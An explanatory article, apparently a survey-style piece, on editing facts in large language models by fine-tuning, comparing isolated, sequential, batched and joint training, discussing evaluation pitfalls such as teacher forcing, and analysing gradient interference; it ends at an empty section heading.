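# Updating a language model by fine-tuning on one fact or on many

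## What it means to train on one fact or on several

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It computes each prediction with its weights, billions of numbers set during training on a large body of writing. What the model can state about the world depends on these weights, which don't change when the world does. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the branch of machine learning that tries to change individual facts in a trained model without retraining it from the start. The simplest method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on text that states the new fact. Anyone who uses it has to choose between training on each changed fact by itself and training on many together, and published experiments support both choices. Much of the conflict between their results comes from differences in how experimenters give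 the model the facts and score its answers.

### From a changed fact to changed weights

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tests for a fact by prompting the model with the subject and relation and checking whether it supplies the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. This section uses three edits as an example: the capital of France becomes Lyon, Michael Jordan's sport becomes baseball, and the Space Needle's location becomes Paris. All three new facts are false. Researchers commonly use false facts because a model cannot have learned them beforehand.

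Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp z_v}{\sum_u \exp z_u}$$

Fine-tuning needs a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answer. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a prompt $x$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

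$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If "Lyon" is a single token with probability 0.001, the loss is 6.9; at probability 0.9 it is 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$. This update pushes the logit for "Lyon" up and the logit for every other token down in proportion to that token's current probability, so it pushes "Paris" down the most.

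*KLOD* (2026) points out that this loss does not distinguish between raising the new answer's logit and lowering all the others, although lowering them can reorder answers that nobody meant to change. The loss also keeps rewarding further change after the new answer is already likely enough. The weights that change also help produce answers about subjects other than France, so training on one fact can change what the model answers about another, an effect known as interference.

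A step is one adjustment of the weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets its size. A batch is the set of facts used for one step, which follows the average of the gradients of their losses. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With three facts, a batch size of 1 gives three steps per epoch and a batch size of 3 gives one. Papers on editing also use "batch" for the group of facts that an editor has to insert at once, however many steps that takes. For instance, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) made 20 passes over each such group in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They noticed that smaller groups generally did better with a higher learning rate, probably because there are fewer steps in which to fit the facts.

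### Four ways to train in three facts

In an *isolated edit*, the experimenter trains a copy of the original model on the Lyon change, asks it the test questions, and discards it. The experimenter then repeats this with a fresh copy for the baseball change and another for the Space Needle change. The reported score is the average over the three copies, none of which contains more than one change.

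*Sequential editing* also trains on one fact at a time, but each edit starts from the model the previous edit produced. The model is trained first on the Lyon fact, then on the baseball fact, and then on the Space Needle fact. It is tested on all three after the last edit.

"One fact at a time" can therefore mean isolated edits or edits made in sequence, and the results are very different. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested the same fine-tuning editor on Llama-3-8B both ways. The model answered 56% of the edited questions correctly with isolated edits, but only 23% after 1,000 edits in sequence. The two samples of questions were not identical, but the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to use results from isolated edits as evidence about a model that has to keep its updates.

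The other two regimes train on several facts together. In *single-pass batched editing*, the experimenter splits the facts into groups, such as Lyon and baseball in the first and the Space Needle alone in the second. The model trains on the first group until it gives both answers, then moves on to the second and never returns to the first. *Joint training* goes through all three facts repeatedly, for as many epochs as it takes. Each pass updates the model slightly on each fact, and the model returns to that fact after training on the others.

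In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call joint training breadth-first. They use depth-first for training on each fact until the model has learned it, then moving to the next without returning to earlier ones. They examined the code of existing fine-tuning editors and found that it typically ran depth-first with a batch size of 1. Fine-tuning for nearly every other purpose runs breadth-first.

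Batch size and training regime are separate settings that are easy to confuse. Joint training can use one fact per step, as long as later epochs return to every fact, and single-pass training can use a batch of 80 facts. In the batch-size experiment in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, fine-tuning did best with one fact per batch, but all the runs were single-pass, so it didn't test joint training.

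### The editors

Most of the relevant experiments use FT-M, a fine-tuning editor from *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). It trains one chosen layer of the network and computes the loss only on the answer's words, not the question's. An older, related method, FT-L, tries to fit the whole answer from the prediction at a single position, and Yang and colleagues blame that design for its near-zero scores in their tests.

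*LoRA* (2021) introduced the LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The adapted model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training at rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) updates 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Closed-form editors change a model's weights without fine-tuning. They search for an internal vector that would make the model produce the new object, then solve a least-squares problem to compute the weight change that yields this vector. ROME, from the 2022 paper on locating facts in GPT, does this for one fact, and MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), does it for thousands at once.

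### What the scores measure

*Reliability* is the share of edited facts that the model gives correctly when asked the training question. *Generalization* is the same share when the question is reworded. For example, a model trained on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should also answer "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" *Locality* is the share of unrelated answers that an edit leaves unchanged. If an edit changes Jordan's sport to baseball, Meng and colleagues suggest asking what Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play, since an answer of "baseball" would mean that the edit also affected other players. Many papers write "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality.

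*General capability* is the model's score on ordinary benchmarks after editing. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports it instead of locality, averaging the scores on five tests: exam questions in 57 subjects, questions from Google searches, identifying the sentiment of film reviews, German-English translation and school arithmetic.

Most of the facts come from three test sets. One of these, ZsRE, originates in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which attached natural-language questions to relations for a different purpose, extracting facts from text. Each ZsRE editing record contains a question with its new answer, a paraphrase, and an unrelated question. Meng and colleagues describe their new answers as true facts, while Yang and colleagues describe theirs as counterfactual.

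CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to which a model assigns low probability before the edit. In its original scoring, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is much easier to achieve than getting the model to output the new object. Many experimenters test generalization with CounterFact's "rewordings", which put irrelevant text before the original question, such as a stranger's name before a question about the baseball player Dave Winfield. A low score on this test may show that the model is easy to distract, but it is little evidence of whether the model can handle a paraphrase.

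QAEdit is the newest of the three. Yang and colleagues assembled its 19,249 entries from three established question-answering sets. In one entry, the training question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the answer is Horacio Coppola, the rewording is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and the locality question concerns a clock tower in London. They test a model only on questions it got wrong before the edit.

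Locality scores depend heavily on which unrelated questions the test includes. ZsRE uses randomly drawn questions, while CounterFact uses questions about neighbours, which are other subjects that have the old object. For the Space Needle, these would be other sights in Seattle. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on single facts, the locality score fell from 24.2% to 23.2% on ZsRE and from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact.

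ZsRE's locality score has a further problem: it compares the edited model's answer with the data set's answer, which the unedited model may never have given. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 ZsRE locality questions and found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the data set's answer on about a third of them. On the rest, there was no correct answer for an edit to damage, yet the model scored 37.6% under a common scoring method.

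### How the test inflates the score

That way of marking is called *teacher forcing*. The tester gives the model the correct answer's earlier words and asks only for the next one. Suppose the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have started with "Illinois". It gets the first word wrong, but the tester then supplies "Massachusetts", and after that word "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. The model gets three tokens out of four right, so the usual score is 0.75. A real user has no correct answer to supply, so the model continues from its own output, and one wrong token affects everything after it. For this reason, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core metric.

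Teacher forcing raises scores even for unedited models. On ZsRE, Pohl and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% with teacher forcing and 6.6% when it generated freely. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured 45.7% and 18.1% for the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After editing with AlphaEdit, a successor of ROME and MEMIT, the model scored 96.2% and 78.0% on the same two tests.

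Testers also tend to cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which affects FT-M's score more than teacher forcing does. Yang and colleagues made isolated edits to Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit facts, then asked the training questions again word for word. FT-M scored 100% with or without teacher forcing, but only 20.2% when the model could generate until it stopped by itself. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" repeatedly. Another gave the correct "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

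The first output contains the right answer but fails because the grading instructions count repetition as an error. The second output is false. Older editing code left out the end-of-sequence token, which trains a model to stop after its answer. Yang and colleagues added it for every editor they compared in their later paper. So some of the fall to 20.2% reflects a missing stop signal, and the model may have learned the fact well enough.

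The best-known figure in this debate also comes from isolated edits. Yang and colleagues found that six editors averaged 38.5% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7B-chat, whereas earlier evaluation practice had put such editors at about 96%. Their stricter test let the model generate freely and stop on its own, put a short task instruction before the question, and used a second language model as judge. QAEdit is a little harder than its predecessors, but that is not the main cause of the drop, because across three models the stricter test also cut the average to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. Interference between edits is not the cause either, since every edit was made to a fresh copy of the model.

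The average is 38.5%, but scores range from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the model's weights, to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for FT-M. Without GRACE and WISE, which also uses a separate memory, the remaining four editors average 52%. A fair starting point for fine-tuning on this test is therefore closer to 60% than to either headline number.

Changing the test can even reverse the ranking of two editing methods. On CounterFact with GPT-J, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT scored 86.6% and a LoRA adapter 68.8% when success meant that the new object was more likely than the old one. When they scored token by token, MEMIT got 31.2% and LoRA 35.6%. Scores for facts trained alone and facts trained together are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test.

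## Experiments in which a fact is learned better alone

Yang and colleagues tested FT-M on three models and three test sets, scoring every run with their stricter test. In one of these nine comparisons, on Llama-3-8B, reliability fell from 56% for isolated edits to 23% after 1,000 sequential edits. Each cell of the table gives the reliability of isolated edits, then the reliability after 1,000 sequential edits, both in percent.

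| Test set | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAEdit | 61.1 → 53.1 | 56.2 → 45.4 | 56.0 → 22.9 |
| ZsRE | 56.2 → 51.7 | 44.1 → 46.5 | 70.6 → 1.3 |
| CounterFact | 86.7 → 59.2 | 73.3 → 53.8 | 91.6 → 8.0 |

Eight of the nine scores were lower after 1,000 edits than after one. The exception was Mistral-7B on ZsRE, which rose slightly. The size of the drop depended more on the model than on the facts. On QAEdit, Llama-2-7B-chat lost 8 points and Mistral-7B lost 11, so both still answered about half of the questions correctly. Llama-3-8B lost 33 points on QAEdit and nearly its whole score on the other two sets. The drops were similar when the QAEdit questions were reworded, with Llama-2-7B-chat falling from 56.0% to 46.1%, Mistral-7B from 50.3% to 38.1%, and Llama-3-8B from 57.6% to 27.1%.

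### What the thousand edits damaged

Part of the QAEdit gap may come from using different questions. For the isolated edits, Yang and colleagues edited each model on every question it had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. For the sequential edits, they used 1,000 questions that all three models had got wrong, which probably concern more obscure facts. This could explain a good share of an 8-point drop, but it can't explain a 33-point drop. The paper also mentions no such filter for CounterFact, where every model lost at least 19 points.

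It is harder to say what Llama-3-8B lost. After the thousandth edit, it still scored 92.5% on QAEdit and 87.9% on ZsRE under teacher forcing, but 1.3% on ZsRE under the strict test. Teacher forcing inflates scores, but Gu and colleagues measured 45.7% for an unedited related model, so a model that had lost the new facts altogether would not get near 88%. Rewording the questions lowered the teacher-forced scores only a little, to 85.0% on QAEdit and 82.7% on ZsRE. Much of the new knowledge therefore seems to survive in the weights, even though the model usually fails to produce it when it has to write the whole answer itself.

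Unrelated answers got worse by more than the edited facts did. On QAEdit, locality fell from 84.8% with isolated edits to 7.2% after the sequence for Llama-2-7B-chat, from 94.3% to 20.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 61.0% to 0.4% for Llama-3-8B. The 61.0% figure shows that a single edit already harmed Llama-3-8B more than the other two models. FT-M's updates may have been too large for it, in which case smaller updates would have narrowed the gap between one edit and a thousand.

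When used to write facts one after another on Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME fell from 58.5% to 0.1% and MEMIT from 55.2% to 0.2%. Fine-tuning also got worse in this test, but by much less than the other editors.

In one respect these numbers don't show that a fact is *learned* better alone, since sequential editing also trains on each fact by itself. A test after the last edit can't separate the effect of edits made before a fact from the effect of edits made after it. Yang and colleagues separated these effects for MEMIT in a small experiment with 100 facts in five groups of 20, retesting all the earlier groups after each new one. The first group scored high at first but lost that score as later groups were added, and the later groups scored lower even when first tested. They report no such breakdown for FT-M.

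### Groups of up to 80 facts

Unlike sequential editing, single-pass batched editing puts several facts into the same training step. Yang and colleagues tested it on QAEdit with groups of up to 80 facts for FT-M, the most that would fit in their graphics card's memory, and up to 1,000 for MEMIT. With FT-M, Llama-3-8B did best with one fact per group, and its score dropped steeply as the groups grew. With MEMIT, it did best when all the facts were in one group, and its score fell sharply as the groups shrank. No setting reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

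Yang and colleagues suggest that the two editors combine facts differently. MEMIT first works out the change required for each fact separately, then looks for one weight change that serves all of them. FT-M trains on the average loss of the group, which can be low even when one fact has not been learned. If 79 of 80 facts have a loss of zero and the last has a loss of 8, the average is 0.1, about the same as for a single answer with a probability of 0.9, but the model would give the last answer a probability of about 0.0003.

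Neglecting one fact in 80 would cause only a small drop, so neglect can't be the whole explanation unless it is widespread. It would be widespread if larger groups meant less training. Suppose the editor takes 25 steps per group. With one fact per group, 1,000 facts get 25,000 steps, with 25 devoted to each fact. With 80 per group, there are 13 groups and 325 steps. Each fact still takes part in 25 steps, but it supplies only an eightieth of the average gradient in each. Yang and colleagues give neither the number of steps nor the learning rate in the paper or its appendix, so we can't tell whether they compensated for the reduced training.

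Pohl and colleagues noticed that the best learning rate changes with the size of the group, so a comparison of group sizes at one rate may mostly show which size suits that rate. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023), even a slightly higher or lower rate made either the edits or the unrelated answers fail on BERT-base, a small early model. That experiment was unusual because the new labels were the opposite of the ones the model had learned before, so it could reach a low loss just by reversing its output.

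The batch-size experiment supports a practical warning that giving a single-pass fine-tuning editor larger batches of facts to save time, while keeping its usual settings, is likely to produce worse answers. It is weaker evidence that facts learned together necessarily interfere with each other, particularly because a later paper from the same research group got much better results by revisiting every fact.

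### Earlier tests with growing numbers of facts

MEMIT works better on large groups of facts because its designers built it for them. In 2022, Meng and colleagues plotted an editing score against the number of CounterFact edits. The score was the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality, which is low if any of them is low. ROME, which they applied to one fact after another, had a steady score up to 10 facts but got worse from 32 on. MEND, an editor in which a second network turns the gradient for a new fact into a weight change, was already declining at 6.

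Meng and colleagues also compared the editors on 10,000 ZsRE facts with GPT-J, using the model's token predictions rather than freely generated text. MEMIT reached a reliability of 96.7% and fine-tuning 69.6%. ROME reached 21.0%, less than the 26.4% of the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning had done worse than ROME on single facts in many earlier tests. Meng and colleagues thought it did better here because it applied its objective only once, to all the facts, while ROME made 10,000 separate changes. So the evidence in 2022 already counted against writing facts in one after another, but gave little reason to avoid training on them together.

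In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well. They first edited only the facts behind one such question, at most four, and reset the model before the next question. Even with so few edits, fine-tuning was the weakest editing method and often failed to teach the facts. GPT-J recalled 46.9% of its edited facts and Vicuna-7B recalled 21.7%. The researchers trained only one layer and tightly limited how far its weights could move, so the low scores may reflect that limit more than fine-tuning itself.

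Zhong and colleagues then edited the facts behind 100, 1,000 and 3,000 questions at once. Every method that edits weights became less accurate on questions about the consequences of the edited facts. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-J's accuracy under MEMIT fell from 11.8% to 5.4%. Fine-tuning started at 1.4%, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

The same paper's method, MeLLo, keeps the new facts in a list outside the model and looks them up, so it changes no weights. Its accuracy with GPT-J still fell from 38.9% to 14.2% as the number of facts grew, because the search became worse at finding the right entries. With GPT-3.5, the share of questions for which the search returned every relevant fact fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. A score that declines as the number of facts grows therefore doesn't by itself show that updates to shared weights interfere with one another.

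Weak evidence from commercial models points the other way. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to teach the companies' models news items, fictional people, medical guidelines and renamed software functions. The models did best with 50 to 150 distinct facts, the range the companies also recommend. Wu and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and went through each set up to 30 times, so this was joint training with one fact per step. They also tried other batch sizes and learning rates in what they describe as small trials, and report either no improvement or a slight loss, without giving figures.

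### One passage against 200

The most explicit claim that facts interfere when a model learns them together comes from an experiment with short texts instead of triples. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage from an encyclopedia article, the model lists statements that follow from it. The experimenters then train a LoRA adapter on these statements and ask questions about the passage without showing it. They had earlier taught the model to write more useful lists by reinforcing those that led to the best answers.

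With Qwen2.5-7B, the system answered 47.0% of 974 questions correctly when it trained a fresh adapter on each passage, and 43.8% when it trained on all 200 passages in one run. Without training on the passages, the model answered 32.7%. Zweiger and colleagues say the single run's lower score is "likely" due to stronger "gradient interference", meaning that the updates for different passages push the same weights in different directions, but they didn't measure the gradients.

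Results with the other training texts were mixed. When GPT-4.1 wrote the statements, the score was 46.3% for one passage and 39.4% for 200, a larger drop than SEAL's. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote them without the reinforcement phase, the score was slightly higher for 200 passages (41.0%) than for one (39.7%). Training on only the passages themselves made almost no difference, with scores of 33.5% for one passage and 32.2% for 200, against 32.7% without training. With 974 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and more if answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. The 1.3-point increase is well within this noise and SEAL's 3.2-point drop is not far outside it, but the 6.9-point drop with GPT-4.1's statements is harder to attribute to chance.

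The training also differed. The single-passage runs used 10 epochs and a batch size of 1, with each statement as a separate training example. The run on 200 passages used 3 epochs and a batch size of 8, with a whole list as one example and five lists per passage. A list of ten statements would therefore give a single passage 100 training steps, while the joint run took about 375 steps for all 200 passages. Zweiger and colleagues chose these settings by search, so each regime had a fair chance to do well, but because the settings differed, the gap can't be attributed to the number of passages alone. The reinforcement phase also rewarded lists for their effect on one passage at a time. This would favour SEAL in the single-passage test, but it can't explain the drop with GPT-4.1's lists.

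These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper. In a later version, SEAL reportedly scores about 58% on 200 passages, which would reverse the comparison. The claim of interference is too uncertain to rely on much until someone repeats the test with matched training.

Zweiger and colleagues also updated one model on a stream of eight passages and retested the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely.

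### One adapter, from 1 fact to 3,000

None of the experiments so far gives a fact the same training in a larger set as it gets alone. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, come closest. They trained an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1, 10, 50, 100, 500 or 3,000 new facts. Training always lasted 10 epochs, with up to 16 examples per step, so each fact appeared ten times regardless of the size of the set.

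The facts came from DBpedia, a database of triples extracted from Wikipedia. Pletenev and colleagues turned the triples into 21,036 questions and asked the model each one ten times, each time after a different set of example questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right and as highly known if it always did. The new facts came from the 14,373 unknown ones. In some runs they added 1 or 10 paraphrases of each new question, and in others 1 or 10 highly known facts for each new fact. The table gives the percentage of new facts that the model learned.

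| New facts | Nothing added | 1 known fact each | 10 known facts each | 1 paraphrase each | 10 paraphrases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 or 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 500 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 92 | 48 | 97 | 99 |

Pletenev and colleagues correctly write that ten epochs are not enough for the model to learn all 3,000 facts, but the shortfall is only 2%, the same as for 100 facts. On this measure, a fact trained among 3,000 was learned practically as well as a fact trained alone. The measure is lenient, since an answer counts if the correct name appears anywhere in it. A model that gave the right name and then rambled would pass here but fail the strict test on which FT-M scored 56%. A stricter test might therefore show that some facts were learned less well.

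The known facts caused the drop to 48%. The amount of training can't explain it, because adding ten paraphrases of each new fact instead also gives 33,000 examples, and the score stays at 99%. Each paraphrase repeats the same answer, so the model trains on each new answer 110 times instead of 10. Known facts add no practice on the new answers and lengthen the gap between repetitions, from about 190 steps with 3,000 new facts alone to about 2,060 with ten known facts for each new one. Pletenev and colleagues interpret the result as slower learning rather than a limit on what the adapter can hold. A longer training run would test this interpretation.

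The known facts did help the model keep what it knew before. Pletenev and colleagues counted the questions on which the model got worse, such as those it always answered correctly before training but only sometimes afterwards. After training on 3,000 new facts alone, the model got worse on 23.5% of all questions, compared with 20.2% when training included one known fact per new one and 14.9% with ten. But with ten, the model learned only half of the new facts, so one known fact per new one seems the better choice. Paraphrases did not help the model keep its earlier knowledge, and with ten per fact it got worse on 25.3% of the questions. Adding ten examples of either kind per new fact also lowered the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

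The clear advantage of learning a fact alone was that it damaged fewer other answers. Answers got worse on 5.3% of the questions after training on a single fact and on 24.5% after training on ten. These two runs are as well matched as any in the literature on this question. Ten facts fit into one batch of 16, so both runs took ten steps and used every fact in each step, and both models learned all their facts. The remaining difference in the training is that each of the ten facts supplied a tenth of the gradient.

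Even so, the damage didn't grow steadily with the number of facts. It fell to 14.8% with 50 facts, then rose slowly to the 23.5% at 3,000. The ten-fact model answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers, and used fewer than half as many different answers as the original model. Pletenev and colleagues found this fault in models trained on very few examples, mostly new facts. A different choice of ten facts might have done less harm.

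The single-fact run also had side effects. The original model declined to answer 3,189 times, but after ten training steps on one fact it declined only 758 times. Most of the questions on which the fine-tuned model improved were ones the original model had refused to answer.

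## How training on one fact changes the answer to another

Zweiger and colleagues suspected gradient interference but did not measure it. A short calculation shows when a gradient step on one fact raises or lowers the loss on another.

### Dilution and conflict

Let facts $i$ and $j$ have losses $L_i$ and $L_j$ with gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, each a list with one number for every trained weight. A step on fact $i$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_i$. If the step is small, the loss on fact $j$ changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

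$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Training on fact $i$ also lowers the loss on fact $j$ if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* to explain why models forget old answers while learning new ones.

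The inner product of two gradients equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Many researchers report only the cosine, which shows whether a step on one fact helps or harms another, but not by how much.

A step on a batch of $B$ facts follows the average of their gradients, so the loss on fact $j$ changes by

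$$\Delta L_j \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\,\|g_j\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{k \neq j} \langle g_k, g_j \rangle$$

The first term is the fact's own contribution, divided by $B$. This *dilution* slows learning even if the facts are unrelated. The second term comes from the other facts in the batch. Negative inner products in this term are called *conflict*, and they cancel some or all of the fact's own progress.

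Suppose a model has two weights, and two facts have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is −0.8. A step on either fact alone lowers its loss by $\eta$. The average gradient is $(0.1, 0.3)$, so a step on both together lowers each loss by only $0.1\eta$. In that joint step, each fact's own gradient lowers its loss by $0.5\eta$, and the other fact's gradient raises it by $0.4\eta$.

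This happens even when the two facts are not in the same batch. Suppose the model takes a step on fact 1 and then a separate step on fact 2. The first loss falls by $\eta$ and then rises by $0.8\eta$, while the second rises by $0.8\eta$ and then falls by $\eta$. Both end up $0.2\eta$ lower, the same as after one batch step with twice the learning rate. Ten batch steps at the original rate lower each loss by $\eta$, as much as a single step does for a fact trained alone. To first order, then, the result depends on the number and size of the steps, not on whether the two facts share a step.

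How long the model trains on one fact before moving on also matters. Suppose the gradients stay constant and training on fact 1 continues until its loss has fallen by 1. This raises the loss on fact 2 by 0.8, so that loss must then fall by 1.8 to end 1 below its starting point. Training on fact 2 for that long raises the loss on fact 1 by 1.44, leaving it 0.44 higher than before any training. Yet the weight change $(-1, -3)$ would have lowered both losses by 1. When the inner product of the gradients is negative, a small gradient step on one fact raises the loss on the other, but the model may still be able to learn both.

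Some training methods remove the conflicting part of each gradient. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this for two parts of their loss function in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. When the two gradients have a negative inner product, the method subtracts from each the component that opposes the other. For the two facts above, this gives an average gradient of $(0.18, 0.54)$, which has the same direction as before and is 1.8 times as long. For two gradients of equal length, the method therefore has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

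Conflict between gradients is also limited in large batches. If all $B$ gradients in a batch have the same length, their average cosine with one another can't be lower than $-1/(B-1)$, which is −0.013 for 80 facts. The loss on individual facts can still rise, but a small enough step always lowers the average loss of the batch. Dilution has no such limit, so it matters a lot whether Yang and colleagues gave FT-M more steps when they enlarged its groups.

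### How the gradients change during training

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of one training example on another into three factors. One is the gap between the model's prediction and the training answer, and another is how similarly the logits for the two examples depend on the weights. The third adjusts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports that in a small network for handwritten digits, the ranking of similarities between digits stayed fairly stable for most of the training. The gap shrinks as the model learns. If the training answer is "Lyon", the gap is 0.999 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 when the probability has reached 0.9.

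Facts that the model has already learned therefore add little to a batch's gradient, but they still count in the division by $B$, so they reduce the contribution of the facts it hasn't learned yet.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that confidently gave wrong details about people absent from their training data. Fine-tuning on facts about these people quickly degraded what the models knew about others, while the new facts took longer to learn.

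The shrinking gap makes the first-order formula underestimate overwriting. A learned fact has a small gradient, so the formula predicts little harm from later edits. Suppose "Lyon" has a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" has 0.1. The loss is 0.11, and the logit for "Lyon" is 2.2 higher than the logit for "Paris". A later edit that reduces this lead by 3 puts "Paris" ahead again and raises the loss to 1.17, while the first-order formula predicts a loss of only 0.41.

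The formula leaves out curvature, the rate at which a gradient changes as the weights move. Nguyen and colleagues include it in a condition for an edit to survive. They follow the margin $m$, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. If the margin is $\gamma$ after the edit and a later update changes the weights by $\Delta$, the new answer is sure to stay ahead of the old one when

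$$\gamma > -\langle \nabla m, \Delta \rangle + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature. The first term on the right is an inner product again, but unlike the gradient of the loss, the gradient of the margin needn't shrink as the model learns the fact. The second term grows with the square of the update's size, so an update twice as large can do four times the damage even if its direction is harmless to first order.

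Nguyen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters to have a large margin and low curvature. After several revisions of the same facts, these adapters had a forgetting rate of 27.5% on unrelated knowledge, compared with 46.1% for F-Learning, which makes the model forget the old answer before learning the new one. This fits the condition, but because the comparison is between two whole training methods, we can't tell how much of the gain came from lower curvature.

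### Optimizers and larger steps

The calculation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. When the gradients are steady, Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$, however small its gradient. In the two-fact example, it would turn the average gradient $(0.1, 0.3)$ into equal steps along both weights. The loss on fact 1 would fall by $\eta$ and the loss on fact 2 would rise by $0.2\eta$, although plain gradient descent would lower both. Adam also carries part of the earlier gradients into each step, so a step on one fact still contains some of the previous fact's gradient, an effect that Ren's analysis leaves out.

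A higher learning rate can't always replace missing steps either. A common rule for Adam is to raise the rate with the square root of the batch size, so going from a batch of 1 to 1,024 would raise it 32-fold. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that the best rate rose only about threefold. They suspect that large steps fail because they require predicting the loss too far from the current weights. They trained a small model from scratch on web text, so the factor may differ for fine-tuning on facts. Still, their result suggests that a higher learning rate can't be relied on to make up for the steps lost by enlarging the batch without adding passes through the data.

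### Why steps on single facts can damage other abilities

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues suggest that training on one fact per step also destabilizes the model's general capability, because the gradients vary so much from fact to fact. Each gradient has a part shared with the other facts and a part specific to its own subject and wording. Suppose the specific parts have length 1 and point in random directions. They partly cancel, so over 80 single-fact steps with learning rate $\eta$, they move the weights by about $9\eta$. If each of the 80 steps instead averages the gradients of 80 new facts, the specific parts move the weights by only about $\eta$.

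For an ability that the model already has, such as translation, the loss is probably near a minimum, so its gradient is small. Random movement then does harm mainly through the curvature of the loss, and this harm grows with the square of the distance moved. In this example, the expected harm is 80 times as large with single-fact steps.

However, the 80 averaged steps use 80 times as many facts. If the model trains on 80 facts in one averaged step at 80 times the learning rate, the weights move as far as they do in 80 single steps. Much of the protection from larger batches may therefore come from moving the weights less. Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems and found that a batch size of 1 could replace a batch size of 16 once they adjusted Adam's settings. They tested the model only on mathematics, not on unrelated abilities, so their result doesn't rule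 out the damage that Yang and colleagues describe. Larger batches did preserve FT-M's general capability under joint training.

### Measurements in language models

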